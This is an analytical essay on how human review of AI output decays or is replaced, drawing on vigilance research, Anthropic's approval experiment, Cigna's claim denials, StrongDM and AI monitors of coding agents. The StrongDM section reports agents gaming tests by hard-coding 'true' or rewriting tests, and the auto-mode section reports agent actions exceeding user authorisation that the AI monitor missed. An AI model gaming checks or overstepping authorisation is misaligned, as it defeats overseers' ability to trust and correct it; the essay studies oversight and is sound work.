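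Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. In Mackworth's data, most of it came within the first hour, and performance then levelled off. The decline is gradual in that no single moment marks the loss, but it takes minutes rather than years, and rest can reverse it.

People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which researchers call the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked volunteers to look for a tool among pictures of other objects. When half of the images contained a tool, the volunteers missed 7% of the tools. They missed 16% when one image in ten contained a tool, and 30% when one in a hundred did. The volunteers gave up sooner when tools were rare, which is sensible if there is almost never a tool to find.

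In *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, Fleck and Mitroff (2007) suspected that people had noticed many of the missed targets but had already pressed "no" out of habit. When volunteers could correct their previous answer, most of the tendency to miss rare targets disappeared. Wolfe and colleagues (2007) repeated the comparison with simulated baggage X-rays in *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks*, and the effect persisted. Volunteers also raised fewer false alarms when targets were rare, which suggests that they could still distinguish targets from other objects but wanted stronger evidence before reporting one.

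The effect also appears among experts doing their normal work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's ordinary screening work over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half had cancer, they missed 12%. This is probably the best evidence that rarity itself lowers detection, because the cases were identical and the radiologists were experienced.

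However, the effect is modest compared with the direct effect of having fewer errors to catch. In the tool experiment, detection fell from 84% to 70% as the target rate fell from 10% to 1%. If reviewers of AI output behaved the same way, a tenfold fall in the error rate would reduce the number of errors caught about twelvefold. A reviewer who catches 70% of errors is also doing much more than nominal review.

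### When reviewers have other work to do

Detection falls much further when checking competes with other tasks. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced "complacency"*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had volunteers fly a simulated aircraft by hand and manage its fuel while an automated system dealt with engine faults. The volunteers had to step in if the automation missed a fault. They caught 82% of its failures when its reliability kept changing, but only 33% when its reliability stayed constant. In a second experiment, volunteers whose only task was to monitor the engine did it well.

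Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed this and later research in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*. They concluded that automation complacency, in which people monitor an automated system less closely than they should, arises mainly when other tasks compete for attention. It affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice doesn't eliminate it. In their account, operators shift attention from a system that seems to be working to tasks that plainly need it.

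This makes a reviewer's workload at least as important as the AI's error rate. A person whose only job is to check AI output may stay reasonably alert, but a programmer who has to approve commands while thinking about a different problem is more like the volunteers flying the simulator.

An experiment with professional recruiters found that better AI can reduce human effort enough to cancel out its advantage. As Collins describes in *Human-AI collaboration*, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua gave recruiters recommendations from an AI that was right either 75% or 85% of the time. Recruiters with the stronger AI spent less time on each résumé, followed its recommendations more blindly, and made less accurate final assessments than those with the weaker AI. Only the recruiters with the weaker AI improved over time.

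### Losses over months and years

The laboratory studies mostly cover hours, whereas organisations worried about decay are usually concerned with years. There is less evidence for slower losses, and most of it comes from models.

One plausible cause is that inattentive reviewers collect misleading evidence about the AI. If the error rate is 2% and a reviewer detects 80% of errors, they find one about every 63 items. If their detection rate slips to 8%, they find one every 625 items. The AI then appears ten times more reliable to them, which seems like a good reason to pay even less attention. Yin and colleagues leave this out of their model by assuming that reviewers know the true error rate. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) allows workers to misjudge what the AI can do and studies how this changes their effort.

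Reviewers may also lose the skill to recognise errors. *The Institutional Window* (2026) sets out a model in which people learn by working through cases where the AI fails, and lose skill when they leave cases to the AI. The share of cases they must work on themselves to keep their skill constant is:

required share = γ / (φ × π + γ)

If the amount people learn from a failure is ten times the rate at which their skill fades, they must work on half of all cases when the AI fails 10% of the time, and on 91% when it fails 1% of the time. The paper calculates that a radiology department would need its radiologists to read more than nine in ten cases without decisive help from the AI.

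The model initially assumes that people learn nothing from checking a correct output. If they do learn something, the required share is lower, but it still rises as the AI improves unless they learn as much from checking a correct output as from diagnosing a failure. That seems unlikely for most work, though the size of the difference would have to be measured.

### An experiment with 1,053 testers

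In August 2026, Anthropic published an unusually large test of how well people review an AI agent's actions. Claude Code, its programming tool, can ask the user to approve each action, such as running a command or changing a file. The company wanted to know whether users catch dangerous commands when asked for approval, and whether an AI reviewer, which it calls auto mode, would catch more.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects. They knew someone was evaluating them, but not that the study was about approvals. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed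 text changed, so nothing dangerous ran.

Testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%, while the AI reviewer blocked 937, or 89%. Testers blocked about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests. The AI reviewer's rate did not change with session length.

The testers caught only six of the 116 commands that the AI reviewer missed. Adding the testers as a second check would have raised the overall detection rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

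The fall in detection from 17% to 5% fits the decay view, but the low starting rate fits it less well. Even early in a session, about five in six testers approved a clearly dangerous command. Fatigue during the session can explain the later drop, but not those early approvals. The testers may have brought a habit of clicking "approve" from earlier work, or may never have seen the requests as something to read.

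Each tester also encountered only one dangerous command, so the decline comes from comparing different people at different points. Anthropic doesn't report how the vendor chose when the command appeared. If the timing wasn't random, testers who got through more than 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest, and part of the apparent decline would come from differences between people.

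The artificial setting could have affected the result in either direction. The testers had little reason to protect a codebase that belonged to nobody, and may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real damage. Developers whose own files were at risk might be more careful. But the testers also knew someone was evaluating them, which usually makes people more diligent.

Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result. It sells Claude Code, built the AI reviewer, and used the study to justify making auto mode the default. It reports that business customers who use auto mode produce about 25% more code changes for review. The gap between 13.6% and 89% is too large for modest flaws in the study to explain, but a replication by researchers without a commercial interest would be valuable, ideally with developers working on their own code.

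In real use, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests. This is consistent with low attention but doesn't measure it, because most commands are harmless and a perfectly attentive user would also approve nearly all of them. Users' 39% rejection rate for the plans Claude presents before starting a task is more informative. Some of those rejections are surely about taste and not safety, but they suggest that people still exercise judgment when the AI asks them fewer and more substantial questions.

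The testers did far worse than the subjects of the psychology experiments, who still caught about 70% of rare targets. One likely reason is that searching was the subjects' only task, while an approval request interrupts someone who is trying to finish something else. The closest comparison is the flight simulator, where people with other tasks caught a third of the failures.

### Cigna's claim denials

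A formal review step can stay in place for years while reviewers give it almost no attention. In 2023, the non-profit news organisation ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on how the US health insurer Cigna used a system called PxDx ("procedure to diagnosis"). The software compared the treatment on a claim with the patient's diagnosis. If the two didn't match Cigna's list, it sent the claim to one of the company's doctors for denial. Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds.

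According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Former employees said that doctors signed denials in batches without opening patients' files, and one former doctor said that signing 50 took ten seconds.

Cigna built PxDx because reviewing claims was expensive. Former executives said that the usual process, with a nurse and then a doctor, could cost a few hundred dollars per denial, so it was cheaper to pay small claims without review. PxDx made denials almost free. When Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list in 2014, it expected to deny more than 17,800 extra claims a year and save about $2.4 million. Mistakes cost the company little, because it expected only 5% of patients to appeal.

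Cigna disputes this account. It told ProPublica that the reporting was "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. Cigna (2023) also said that PxDx was neither artificial intelligence nor an algorithm. In a fuller reply, Cigna said that the process covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures and automatically pays 94% of the claims it checks. Medical directors review the claims where the codes don't match, according to Cigna. It added that the checks take place after treatment, so nobody goes without care, and that the savings go to its clients.

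ProPublica reported that two bodies that accredit health insurers opened investigations in 2023, and that a committee of the US House of Representatives asked Cigna for documents. Patients also sued, and in March 2025 a federal judge let them pursue a claim that Cigna had broken its duties to members by leaving medical decisions to an algorithm, but dismissed a claim for wrongful denial of benefits, according to MLex's *Cigna must face trimmed US case over use of AI* (2025).

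The US District Court for the Eastern District of California also found in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) that three of the six plaintiffs could not sue over PxDx, because Cigna had provided unrebutted evidence that it never used the system on their claims. By August 2026 two plaintiffs remained. The parties' *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) mentions a parallel class action in Connecticut and a trial date of November 30, 2027 for the California case. The court has therefore not yet decided whether the doctors' reviews were adequate.

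If ProPublica's account is right, this was nominal review on a very large scale, and it had lasted more than a decade. It is weaker evidence for gradual decay, because nobody reported that Cigna's doctors had once read these files carefully and then slowly stopped. Cigna had previously paid many such claims without any review, and from the start the new process required only a signature. The software was also far simpler than modern AI. The case mainly supports the claim that a legal requirement can keep a formal review step in place whether or not anyone reads the files.

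### How slow decay can end abruptly

As reviewers catch a smaller share of errors, the AI's output must have a higher error rate for review to break even. Decay can therefore eventually make review cost more than it saves, and the formal review step may then continue at a loss until someone notices.

In this example, a firm's AI system produces 10,000 items a day with a 5% error rate. As before, reviewing an item costs $2 and an escaped error costs $100. Reviewers check every item throughout. They catch 80% of errors at first, and this detection rate falls by a tenth of its current level each month.

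| Month | Detection rate | Errors caught a day | Daily gain or loss from review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 400 | $20,000 gain |
| 6 | 43% | 213 | $1,300 gain |
| 12 | 23% | 113 | $8,700 loss |
| 24 | 6% | 32 | $16,800 loss |

Review stops being worthwhile in month 7, but the review log looks the same. If the firm plants known errors in month 24 and finds that reviewers catch 6% of them, it may well abolish review that week, more than a year after review stopped being worthwhile.

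But abolishing review may be the wrong response, because the calculation in the last row treats the 6% detection rate as fixed. If the firm could restore detection to 80%, review would again produce a gain of $20,000 a day, so restoring it would be worthwhile at any cost below that. The all-or-none rule is right only if the firm first estimates what detection rate it could achieve and at what cost.

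Claude Code followed part of this pattern. Anthropic measured a detection rate of only 13.6%, published the result on August 7, 2026, and made auto mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans a week later. For users who hadn't chosen another setting, approving each action stopped being the normal procedure on a single date. But Anthropic replaced the human check with an AI reviewer, and it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Without an earlier measurement, it's also impossible to tell whether users' attention had declined over the years or had always been this low.

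Telling gradual decay from a threshold therefore requires detection rates from well before review ended. But review doesn't always end when people discover that reviewers catch almost nothing. Anthropic was free to change its default, whereas an insurer that must have a doctor sign each denial can't drop the signature, however little the doctor reads before signing.

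## The case for replacement

Supporters of replacement argue that having a person read every item is only one way to catch errors, and that an organisation can stop doing it without losing oversight if its other checks work at least as well. Most of these supporters work in software teams. Wang (2026), in *How the Claude Code team does code review*, argues that knowing whether a person read the code gives an imprecise idea of what could go wrong with a change and which check, automated or human, should catch it.

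The argument for replacement is strongest where human review performs badly. In the example firm, 200 of the 10,000 daily items are faulty. If people read everything but catch only 30% of the errors, about the same share as the doctors checking AI-drafted messages caught, 140 errors get through each day. If automated checks catch 80%, only 40 get through, with nobody reading the items. This comparison depends on whether the automated checks actually catch 80%.

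Software suits this approach because a check can run a program and test what it does without anyone reading the code. Osmani (2026), in *How the Claude Code team thinks about verification*, points out that tests used to be expensive to write, but agents now produce them quickly and teams can run them often at little cost. If a check costs two cents instead of $2, the break-even error rate in the running example falls from 2.5% to 0.025%. The firm can then justify checking everything at error rates far too low to justify human review.

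### StrongDM's software factory

StrongDM sells software that controls which employees can use which systems. In July 2025 three engineers there, including McCarthy, the chief technology officer, started a new team. In *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, McCarthy (2026) sums up the team's charter in two rules: people must not write code, and people must not review it. The engineers write specifications, design tests and watch the results, while AI agents do the programming.

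The first attempts went badly because agents took shortcuts, such as writing code that always returned "true", which passes a narrow test but does nothing useful. An agent could also rewrite a test to match faulty code. Anthropic's *Give Claude a feedback loop* addresses the same problem by having the user save a test before the agent starts on a fix and then blocking the agent from editing it.

StrongDM's solution was to write scenarios, which describe how a customer would use the product from start to finish, and often to store them outside the codebase. Willison (2026), in *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software*, compares this to hiring an outside testing team, which is expensive but very effective. The comparison is weaker if agents keep revising the code until it scores well. The agents learn a little about the hidden scenarios from each score, so they can fit the code to them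 without seeing them.

The team measures success by "satisfaction", the share of scenario runs that would probably satisfy the user, with an AI model helping to judge. If the agents run 200 scenarios 50 times each and 9,700 of the 10,000 runs are satisfactory, the score is 97%. That could mean that every scenario fails occasionally, or that six scenarios fail every time. The second case could be much worse for security software, so someone has to check which scenarios failed.

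StrongDM's product connects to other companies' services, which limit how often a customer can call them and would be risky to test against directly. The company's agents therefore built working copies of six services, including Slack, Jira and Google Docs. According to Willison, a programmer who visited the team in October 2025, the agents worked from each service's public documentation and aimed for full compatibility with the popular code libraries that programs use to connect to it. The team can run thousands of scenarios an hour against these copies and simulate failures that would be dangerous on a live service. However, a copy may lack behaviour that neither the documentation nor the libraries reveal, and a scenario that depends on this behaviour could pass in testing and fail for a customer.

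StrongDM's experience shows that a small team can build working software this way. It is much weaker evidence that the software is as safe as reviewed code, because McCarthy gives no figures for bugs or incidents. The method is also expensive. McCarthy suggests spending at least $1,000 a day per engineer on AI. Willison puts that at $20,000 a month and finds the approach far less interesting at that price.

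### How the Claude Code team reviews code

The team that builds Claude Code has kept some human review. Claude writes about 90% of the product's code, and Wang describes a series of checks that each change goes through:

1. Claude runs the tests and builds the program, and a second agent reviews the change without having seen the first agent's work.
2. After the author submits the change, automated tests run on several platforms, and any failure blocks it.
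3. Several AI reviewers look for bugs in parallel. Other agents vote on whether each finding is real, and a separate AI review looks for security problems.
4. A classifier, which is a model that sorts items into categories, decides whether no person, one person or two people must approve the change.
5. The tests run again on the latest version of the codebase. Anthropic's own staff then use the new version before customers get it in stages.

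If something still goes wrong, the team can switch a feature off or restore an earlier version. Errors that get through then do less damage, which raises the break-even error rate and weakens the case for having a person read each change.

According to *Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026), a developer's commentary on the process, a person must always approve changes to some parts of the code, including billing and the system that installs updates. For most other changes, the team aims to involve at most one person, who can be the author. In the terms used earlier, this is partial review by risk. Its weak point is the classifier, because people other than the author might never look at a dangerous change that it rates as safe.

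Wang reports that the number of changes merged into the product more than doubled from June to September 2026, while the share that the team later undid fell by more than 40%. This is encouraging, but if the number exactly doubled and the share fell by exactly 40%, the team would have undone about 20% more changes. The team also fixes some faults with a further change instead of undoing the original, and the share doesn't include those. Claude may have become better at programming over the same months, which would lower the share even if the checks were no better.

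Human review at Anthropic was fairly thin before it adopted AI review. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that 16% of proposed changes used to receive substantive review comments, and 54% did once the company ran its AI review tool on nearly all of them. Some of the extra comments may be trivial or wrong, but the figures suggest that AI review should be compared with the patchy human review most changes received, not with an ideal reviewer who reads every line.

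### Why an Amazon engineer distrusts repeated approvals

Eric Brandwine, a senior security engineer at Amazon, argues more generally against relying on people. In a June 2026 interview with the technology news site The Register, he said that "humans are not terribly consistent" and that people who repeatedly approve an agent's actions start well but soon do a poor job (reported in Hembree, 2026, *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing*).

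He explains this through the normalization of deviance, in which people skip a procedure, nothing bad happens, and the shortcut becomes normal. His example is a hospital worker who reacts to every alarm on the first day but stops responding after enough false ones.

This is close to the decay view. Brandwine would therefore use human approval judiciously and otherwise rely on automated limits, narrow permissions for each agent and complete records of what each agent did.

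Brandwine argues from experience and analogy, without measuring how well reviewers of AI agents perform. Amazon also sells services for running agents, and would benefit if customers stopped requiring a person to approve each step. An AI reviewer can be consistent and still review badly if it always overlooks a certain kind of mistake, so the case for replacing people has to rest on how many errors people and AI reviewers each catch.

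### How an AI reviewer of agent actions works

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an AI reviewer that decides whether an agent may take an action. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead without review. So do edits to files inside the user's project, because the user can inspect and reverse them later. The reviewer checks the rest, including commands and anything that affects outside systems.

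The reviewer works in two stages. A quick first stage gives a yes-or-no answer and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, a slower second stage reasons through the case and makes the final decision. The reviewer reads the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence the decision. When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent stops and a person takes over.

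On 10,000 real actions by agents that Anthropic staff were using, the second stage cut the share of harmless actions wrongly blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%. But on a separate set of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised, it raised the share missed from 6.6% to 17%. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to.

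Anthropic acknowledges that switching to this reviewer is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully checks every action. The case for replacement is therefore mainly about people who don't check carefully. They may be the majority, judging by the 1,053 testers, who blocked only 13.6% of dangerous commands.

OpenAI has a similar system for Codex, its programming agent. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) illustrates it with 10,000 actions, of which 9,280 stay inside a restricted environment and need no approval. An AI reviewer approves 713 of the other 720 and blocks seven. The agent finds a safer route for four of these and asks the user about three. Under manual approval, the user would have faced all 720 requests. A person might well read three requests more carefully than 720, but that wouldn't catch any harmful action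 among the 713 the AI approved.

### Harm in flagged sessions

Results from real use would be more convincing than tests, and Anthropic has published one comparison of manual and automated approval. It used Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and included only accounts that had agreed to let the company analyse their data. A model graded each session for how much harm the agent did and how explicitly the user had asked for it. The agent did serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automated approval. The rate was also lower with automated approval at every other level of severity that Anthropic tested.

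These are shares of flagged sessions, not all sessions, so the gap depends on how often the safety systems flag each kind of session. The hypothetical figures below show how the same result could arise if both methods were equally safe.

| | Manual approval | Automated approval |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Flagged sessions | 1,000 | 2,625 |
| Flagged sessions with serious unrequested harm | 63 | 63 |
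| Share of flagged sessions | 6.3% | 2.4% |

Automated sessions could be flagged more often for harmless reasons. They tend to run longer, so they contain more actions that might look suspicious. An attempt that the AI reviewer blocks might also trigger a flag, which would count a harmless session in the automated group. If the safety systems instead flag automated sessions less often, the true gap is larger than the reported one. Anthropic doesn't give the total number of sessions, so readers can't tell which is the case.

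Users also chose their own group, because automated approval was not yet the default. Cautious developers working on live systems, where an agent can do far more damage than in a practice project, may have kept manual approval. That would make manual approval look worse than it is. But people who chose automated approval may have given their agents longer and harder tasks, which would make the automated figure look worse. The manual group may also include people who had told Claude Code to stop asking about whole classes of commands, so nobody reviewed those commands.

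The grading could also favour automation. If the model that graded the sessions misses the same kinds of harm as the AI reviewer, it would undercount the harm that the reviewer let through.

The comparison is some evidence that automated approval doesn't greatly increase serious harm, but it can't establish that automated approval cuts serious harm by more than half. A better study would randomly assign users to the two methods and measure serious harm per completed task across all sessions.

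### Shared blind spots

When the same model writes and checks code, it may miss the same mistakes both times. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?*, a commentary on StrongDM, argues that testing is useful because the tester makes different assumptions from the code's author. Using one model for both jobs reduces that difference.

Adding more copies of the same reviewer may help very little. Suppose a model can't recognise a share b of the faults at all, and misses each of the others with probability m. With n copies looking independently, the share that all of them miss is:

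share missed = b + (1 − b) × mⁿ

If a single reviewer misses 20% of faults purely by chance, five reviewers together miss about one fault in 3,000. But if 15% of faults are ones the model can't detect, five reviewers still miss that 15%. The Claude Code team uses votes on findings to remove false alarms, but voting can't recover a bug that no reviewer reported.

Between September 20 and October 27, 2026, the developer who writes as paddo often had another company's model review code after Claude. According to his logs, the second model found a serious bug in 29 of 51 such reviews. He cautions that he ran Claude's reviews at medium effort, that one large change produced 12 of the 29 cases, and that some bugs may have entered the code between the two reviews. The 44 serious bugs came from only about ten changes.

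Another problem with reading the 29 cases as blind spots is that a second review by Claude might also have found some of the bugs. His separate benchmark is more relevant. On one change, a Claude model failed the same two tests in all four runs, while a Google model passed them every time. That is what a blind spot would look like, though it is only one change.

The natural reply is to use different models. If two models each miss 20% of faults, and their misses are independent, only 4% of faults get past both. The benefit is smaller if models from different companies share blind spots, and paddo found one change on which every model failed. About a quarter of the second models' findings were also wrong, so they still need checking. *When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?* (Podkopaev, 2026) proposes giving less weight to AI judges whose outputs are highly correlated. This keeps five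 near-copies from counting as five opinions, but it can't reveal a fault that every judge misses.

Some tests depend much less on a model's judgement. Osmani recommends property tests, in which a developer states a rule that must always hold, such as "an account balance is never negative", and software generates thousands of inputs to try to break it. When a team replaces an old system, it can run both versions on the same inputs and investigate any differences. These methods can find mistakes that neither the writer nor the reviewer thought of. Property tests still require someone to choose the right rule, and comparing versions requires an old system that works correctly.

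A human reviewer doesn't necessarily catch what an AI reviewer misses. The testers in the approval experiment caught very few of the dangerous commands that the AI reviewer missed, though careful experts might do better.

### The true error rate

A second objection is that without some human checks, nobody learns how many errors the automated checks miss. Comparing two AI reviewers gives a reliable estimate only if their misses are unrelated. Suppose each finds 80 bugs, including 64 that both find. The second reviewer found 80% of the first one's bugs, so if it also finds 80% of all bugs, there are 100 in total. But if there are another 50 bugs that neither reviewer can recognise, the estimate is still 100 when the true number is 150.

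Teams that favour replacement reply that real use reveals errors. The Claude Code team tracks its revert and incident rates, and would treat a rise as a sign it had cut human review too far. According to paddo, it also turns each past incident into a test for its AI reviewer and drops any change that doesn't improve the reviewer's score. This is a sensible way to avoid repeating known failures.

It works much less well for faults that users don't notice. If a payment page breaks, customers complain within hours. But one of the bugs in paddo's logs would have let one user read another user's files, and a fault like that could go unnoticed for years. Having people approve the riskiest changes doesn't fully solve the problem, because it gives no error rate for the changes classified as safe. To estimate that rate, someone has to review some of those changes too, ideally a random sample. The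 objection is therefore strong against StrongDM's complete ban on human review, but weaker against moving most of the reading to machines.

### Who is responsible

If nobody has read the code, it may be unclear who is responsible for it. The Stanford commentary raises the question of who would be liable if an access-control system failed because of an error no person ever saw: the engineers who designed the process, the company whose model wrote the code, or the company that sold the product. It adds that customers couldn't judge the risk even if the seller disclosed everything, because there is no standard for what satisfaction score is good enough.

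Brandwine's answer is "accountability end to end". At Amazon, each agent has its own identity, and records show whom it acted for. If his agent writes a script that causes an outage, he says, he is still responsible. The Claude Code team has a similar rule, "You land it, you own it". Anthropic's *AI in the PR review loop* goes further, saying that customers who use the company's AI code reviewer need a setting that requires approval from a person responsible for the affected code.

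Naming an owner makes it clear who inside the company must deal with a failure. It may be more honest than nominal review, in which a person takes the blame for a decision they had no real chance to check. But it doesn't compensate a customer. According to the Stanford commentary, sellers of AI-built software still use the standard contract terms that disclaim most liability. Such terms give sellers less reason to pay for good checks, whether human or automated.

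According to the commentary, a confident seller could offer a warranty based on its satisfaction scores or on the range of scenarios it tests. As of February 2026, no seller had offered one, partly because insurers had no way to price the risk.

It is also hard to take responsibility for software without understanding it. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that nobody on the Claude Code team keeps a complete mental model of the codebase. The Stanford commentary warns that when such software fails, people may no longer know enough to find out why. Restoring an earlier version can end an outage before anyone understands the cause, but it can't undo a data leak.

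## Did review in software fall by degrees or in steps?

Software development is the most direct test of the three views, because programming tools record what people approve and when. Two kinds of review leave such records. While an AI agent is working, its user may have to approve individual actions, such as running a command. Once the code is finished, its author submits a pull request, a proposed change that colleagues can read, comment on and approve before it is added to the product. Where people have stopped approving individual actions, they have mostly done so by changing a setting or having a company change it for them. Review of pull requests has declined more gradually.

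### From approving actions to interrupting them

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions, including Claude Code sessions from late 2025 and early 2026. New users, defined as those with fewer than 50 sessions, used full auto-approve in roughly 20% of sessions. Users who had reached 750 sessions used it in over 40%. Anthropic describes the increase as gradual and thinks it reflects steadily growing trust.

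That is true of the average, but individual users may have changed all at once, like the firms that each stopped reviewing at a different time. The average would climb just as smoothly if a fifth of users each made a single, permanent switch, some after 60 sessions and some after 700.

The heaviest users may also have been different from the start. The analysis covers people who signed up after September 19, 2025, and Anthropic published it five months later, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. If such people prefer auto-approve from their first week, part of the rise comes from lighter users dropping out of the comparison. Anthropic adds that manual approval was the default, so some people may have needed time to set the tool up the way they wanted.

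Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. (A turn is the work from a user's message until Claude stops.) Anthropic suggests that these users have replaced approval with monitoring, which would support the replacement view.

The evidence for careful monitoring is modest. In Anthropic's sample, users made 32% of interruptions to supply missing technical context or a correction, and 17% because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. If experienced users have the same mix of reasons, they correct Claude mid-task in about 3% of turns. A user who approves each action can also stop the agent by refusing, without interrupting it. Switching to auto-approve removes that option, so interruptions could rise even if people were stopping the agent less often overall.

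Anthropic found that the longest stretches of uninterrupted work grew smoothly from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, which is mild evidence against a threshold. A better model makes fewer errors from the day it comes out, so with a threshold, all the users close to their break-even rate would have a reason to stop checking at about the same time, and these stretches would jump in length. But users may take weeks to notice that a model has improved, and this measure describes only the longest turn in a thousand. The median turn stayed at around 45 seconds.

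### Rules that switch off whole classes of approval

Claude Code users can also write allow-rules, which let the agent run certain commands without asking. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written one for shell commands, and that the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. At that pace, it would have taken roughly another year to reach 100%.

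This looks like a gradual decline across all users, but each rule is a sharp step for the person who writes it. Many of the rules are also very broad. About 5% of users allowed any shell command, and another 43% had a rule allowing a program such as Python. Anthropic considers this essentially equivalent, since an agent that can run any Python script can do almost anything. If both figures are shares of all active users, as they appear to be, nearly everyone who had written a rule had given up approval almost completely. They may not have realised it, because "allow Python" sounds like a small concession.

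Other users turned permission checks off from the start, so they were never asked to approve a command. A quarter of interactive sessions began this way, though the share of users may differ because heavy users account for more sessions. Still, 62% of users had at some point either turned the checks off or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command.

### How a default moves many users at once

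On August 14, 2026, Claude Code's AI reviewer, auto mode, became the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans. Users who had never chosen a mode moved to it automatically, while those who had chosen a different one might see a single prompt asking whether to switch. Nothing changed for users who had fixed their default or whose administrator had fixed it for them. Large enterprise customers kept the old default for the time being.

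Suppose that, of 1,000 users, 550 have never touched the setting, 250 start with permission checks off, and 200 have chosen manual approval as their default. Before the change, 750 users (75%) get prompts to approve Claude Code's actions. The next day, only 200 (20%) do, even though none of the 550 users affected chose to switch, and the agent's error rate and the effort of reading a command stayed the same.

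A default therefore has the same effect across thousands of users that a cost threshold is supposed to have within one firm, but the cause is different. The vendor decides for everyone, including users for whom checking may still have been worthwhile. Anthropic made the change after comparing its AI reviewer with human testers, and at the same time stopped charging these users for the extra computing the reviewer needs. Having a cheap substitute seems to have mattered more than any small change in the cost of human review.

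The change also added checks for some users. Auto mode ignores allow-rules as broad as the Python one, so the AI reviewer examines commands that those users had exempted from any check. According to Anthropic, the payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode because constant requests were pushing its engineers to turn off permission checks entirely.

Administrators can produce the same kind of step inside a company. Garner Health used its central settings to make auto mode the default for all 550 employees. In October, Anthropic announced that it would extend the default to most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans the following week. It said it would email enterprise administrators before switching their organisations. Human approvals should therefore fall slowly in the first half of 2026 and in several steps in the second half, on dates that Anthropic and its customers' administrators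 chose.

### A company that doubled its output

The most useful record for pull requests is *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at an unnamed mid-sized business software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told engineers to double their output within a year using AI. The company supplied the data, but the researchers, mostly from Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, analyzed it without the company's involvement.

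The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share that received an AI review rose from about 19% to about 84% and overtook human review soon after the June announcement. A smaller share of human reviews also included a written comment. Such reviews fell from about 39% of pull requests to about 21%, while approvals without a comment stayed at about 50%.

This is a large decline, but it followed a large increase in workload. There were 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many reviewers. The fixed-capacity baseline described earlier helps show whether a shortage of reviewers explains the whole decline. If each person had reviewed as many pull requests as before, coverage would have fallen to 1.5/3.1, or 48%, of its starting level. The table applies this baseline to the company's figures, assuming that the starting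 shares still held in early 2025.

| | Start | April 2026 | Predicted by fixed capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% | 43% |
| Human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% | 19% |

Commented reviews fell almost exactly as much as they would if reviewers had a fixed capacity. Consistent with this, the study found that the median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout. Reviewers seem to have had a fairly constant amount of careful attention to give and had to spread it over more code, which can explain the decline without a threshold.

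Total coverage held up much better than it would have if reviewers' capacity were fixed, because they roughly doubled their silent approvals. The decay view predicts this pattern, in which the formal step survives while its content shrinks. But a silent approval doesn't necessarily mean the reviewer barely looked. A colleague may read a change carefully and find nothing wrong, and AI reviewers may already have pointed out the small problems that people used to comment on.

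The average also doesn't show how the number of pull requests without human review grew. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were 310 in April 2026. About 11 of the original 100 had no human review, compared with about 99 of the 310. Human-reviewed pull requests rose from 89 to about 211 over the same period, so people reviewed more even as the number without human review grew ninefold.

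Reviewers don't appear to have singled out AI-written code. A study by He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month and found that those labelled as AI-written were just as likely to receive a human review as the others. The AI-labelled pull requests also took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge. Late in the period, the company began to approve some changes automatically after an AI review. That would be a step, but the published figures don't isolate its effect on the share of changes that humans reviewed.

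Quality didn't obviously suffer. The share of pull requests that undid earlier ones fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but note that these measures miss many defects and outages. They also consider the company an unusually favourable case, since it encouraged AI use and didn't limit spending.

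### Thinner review in open-source projects

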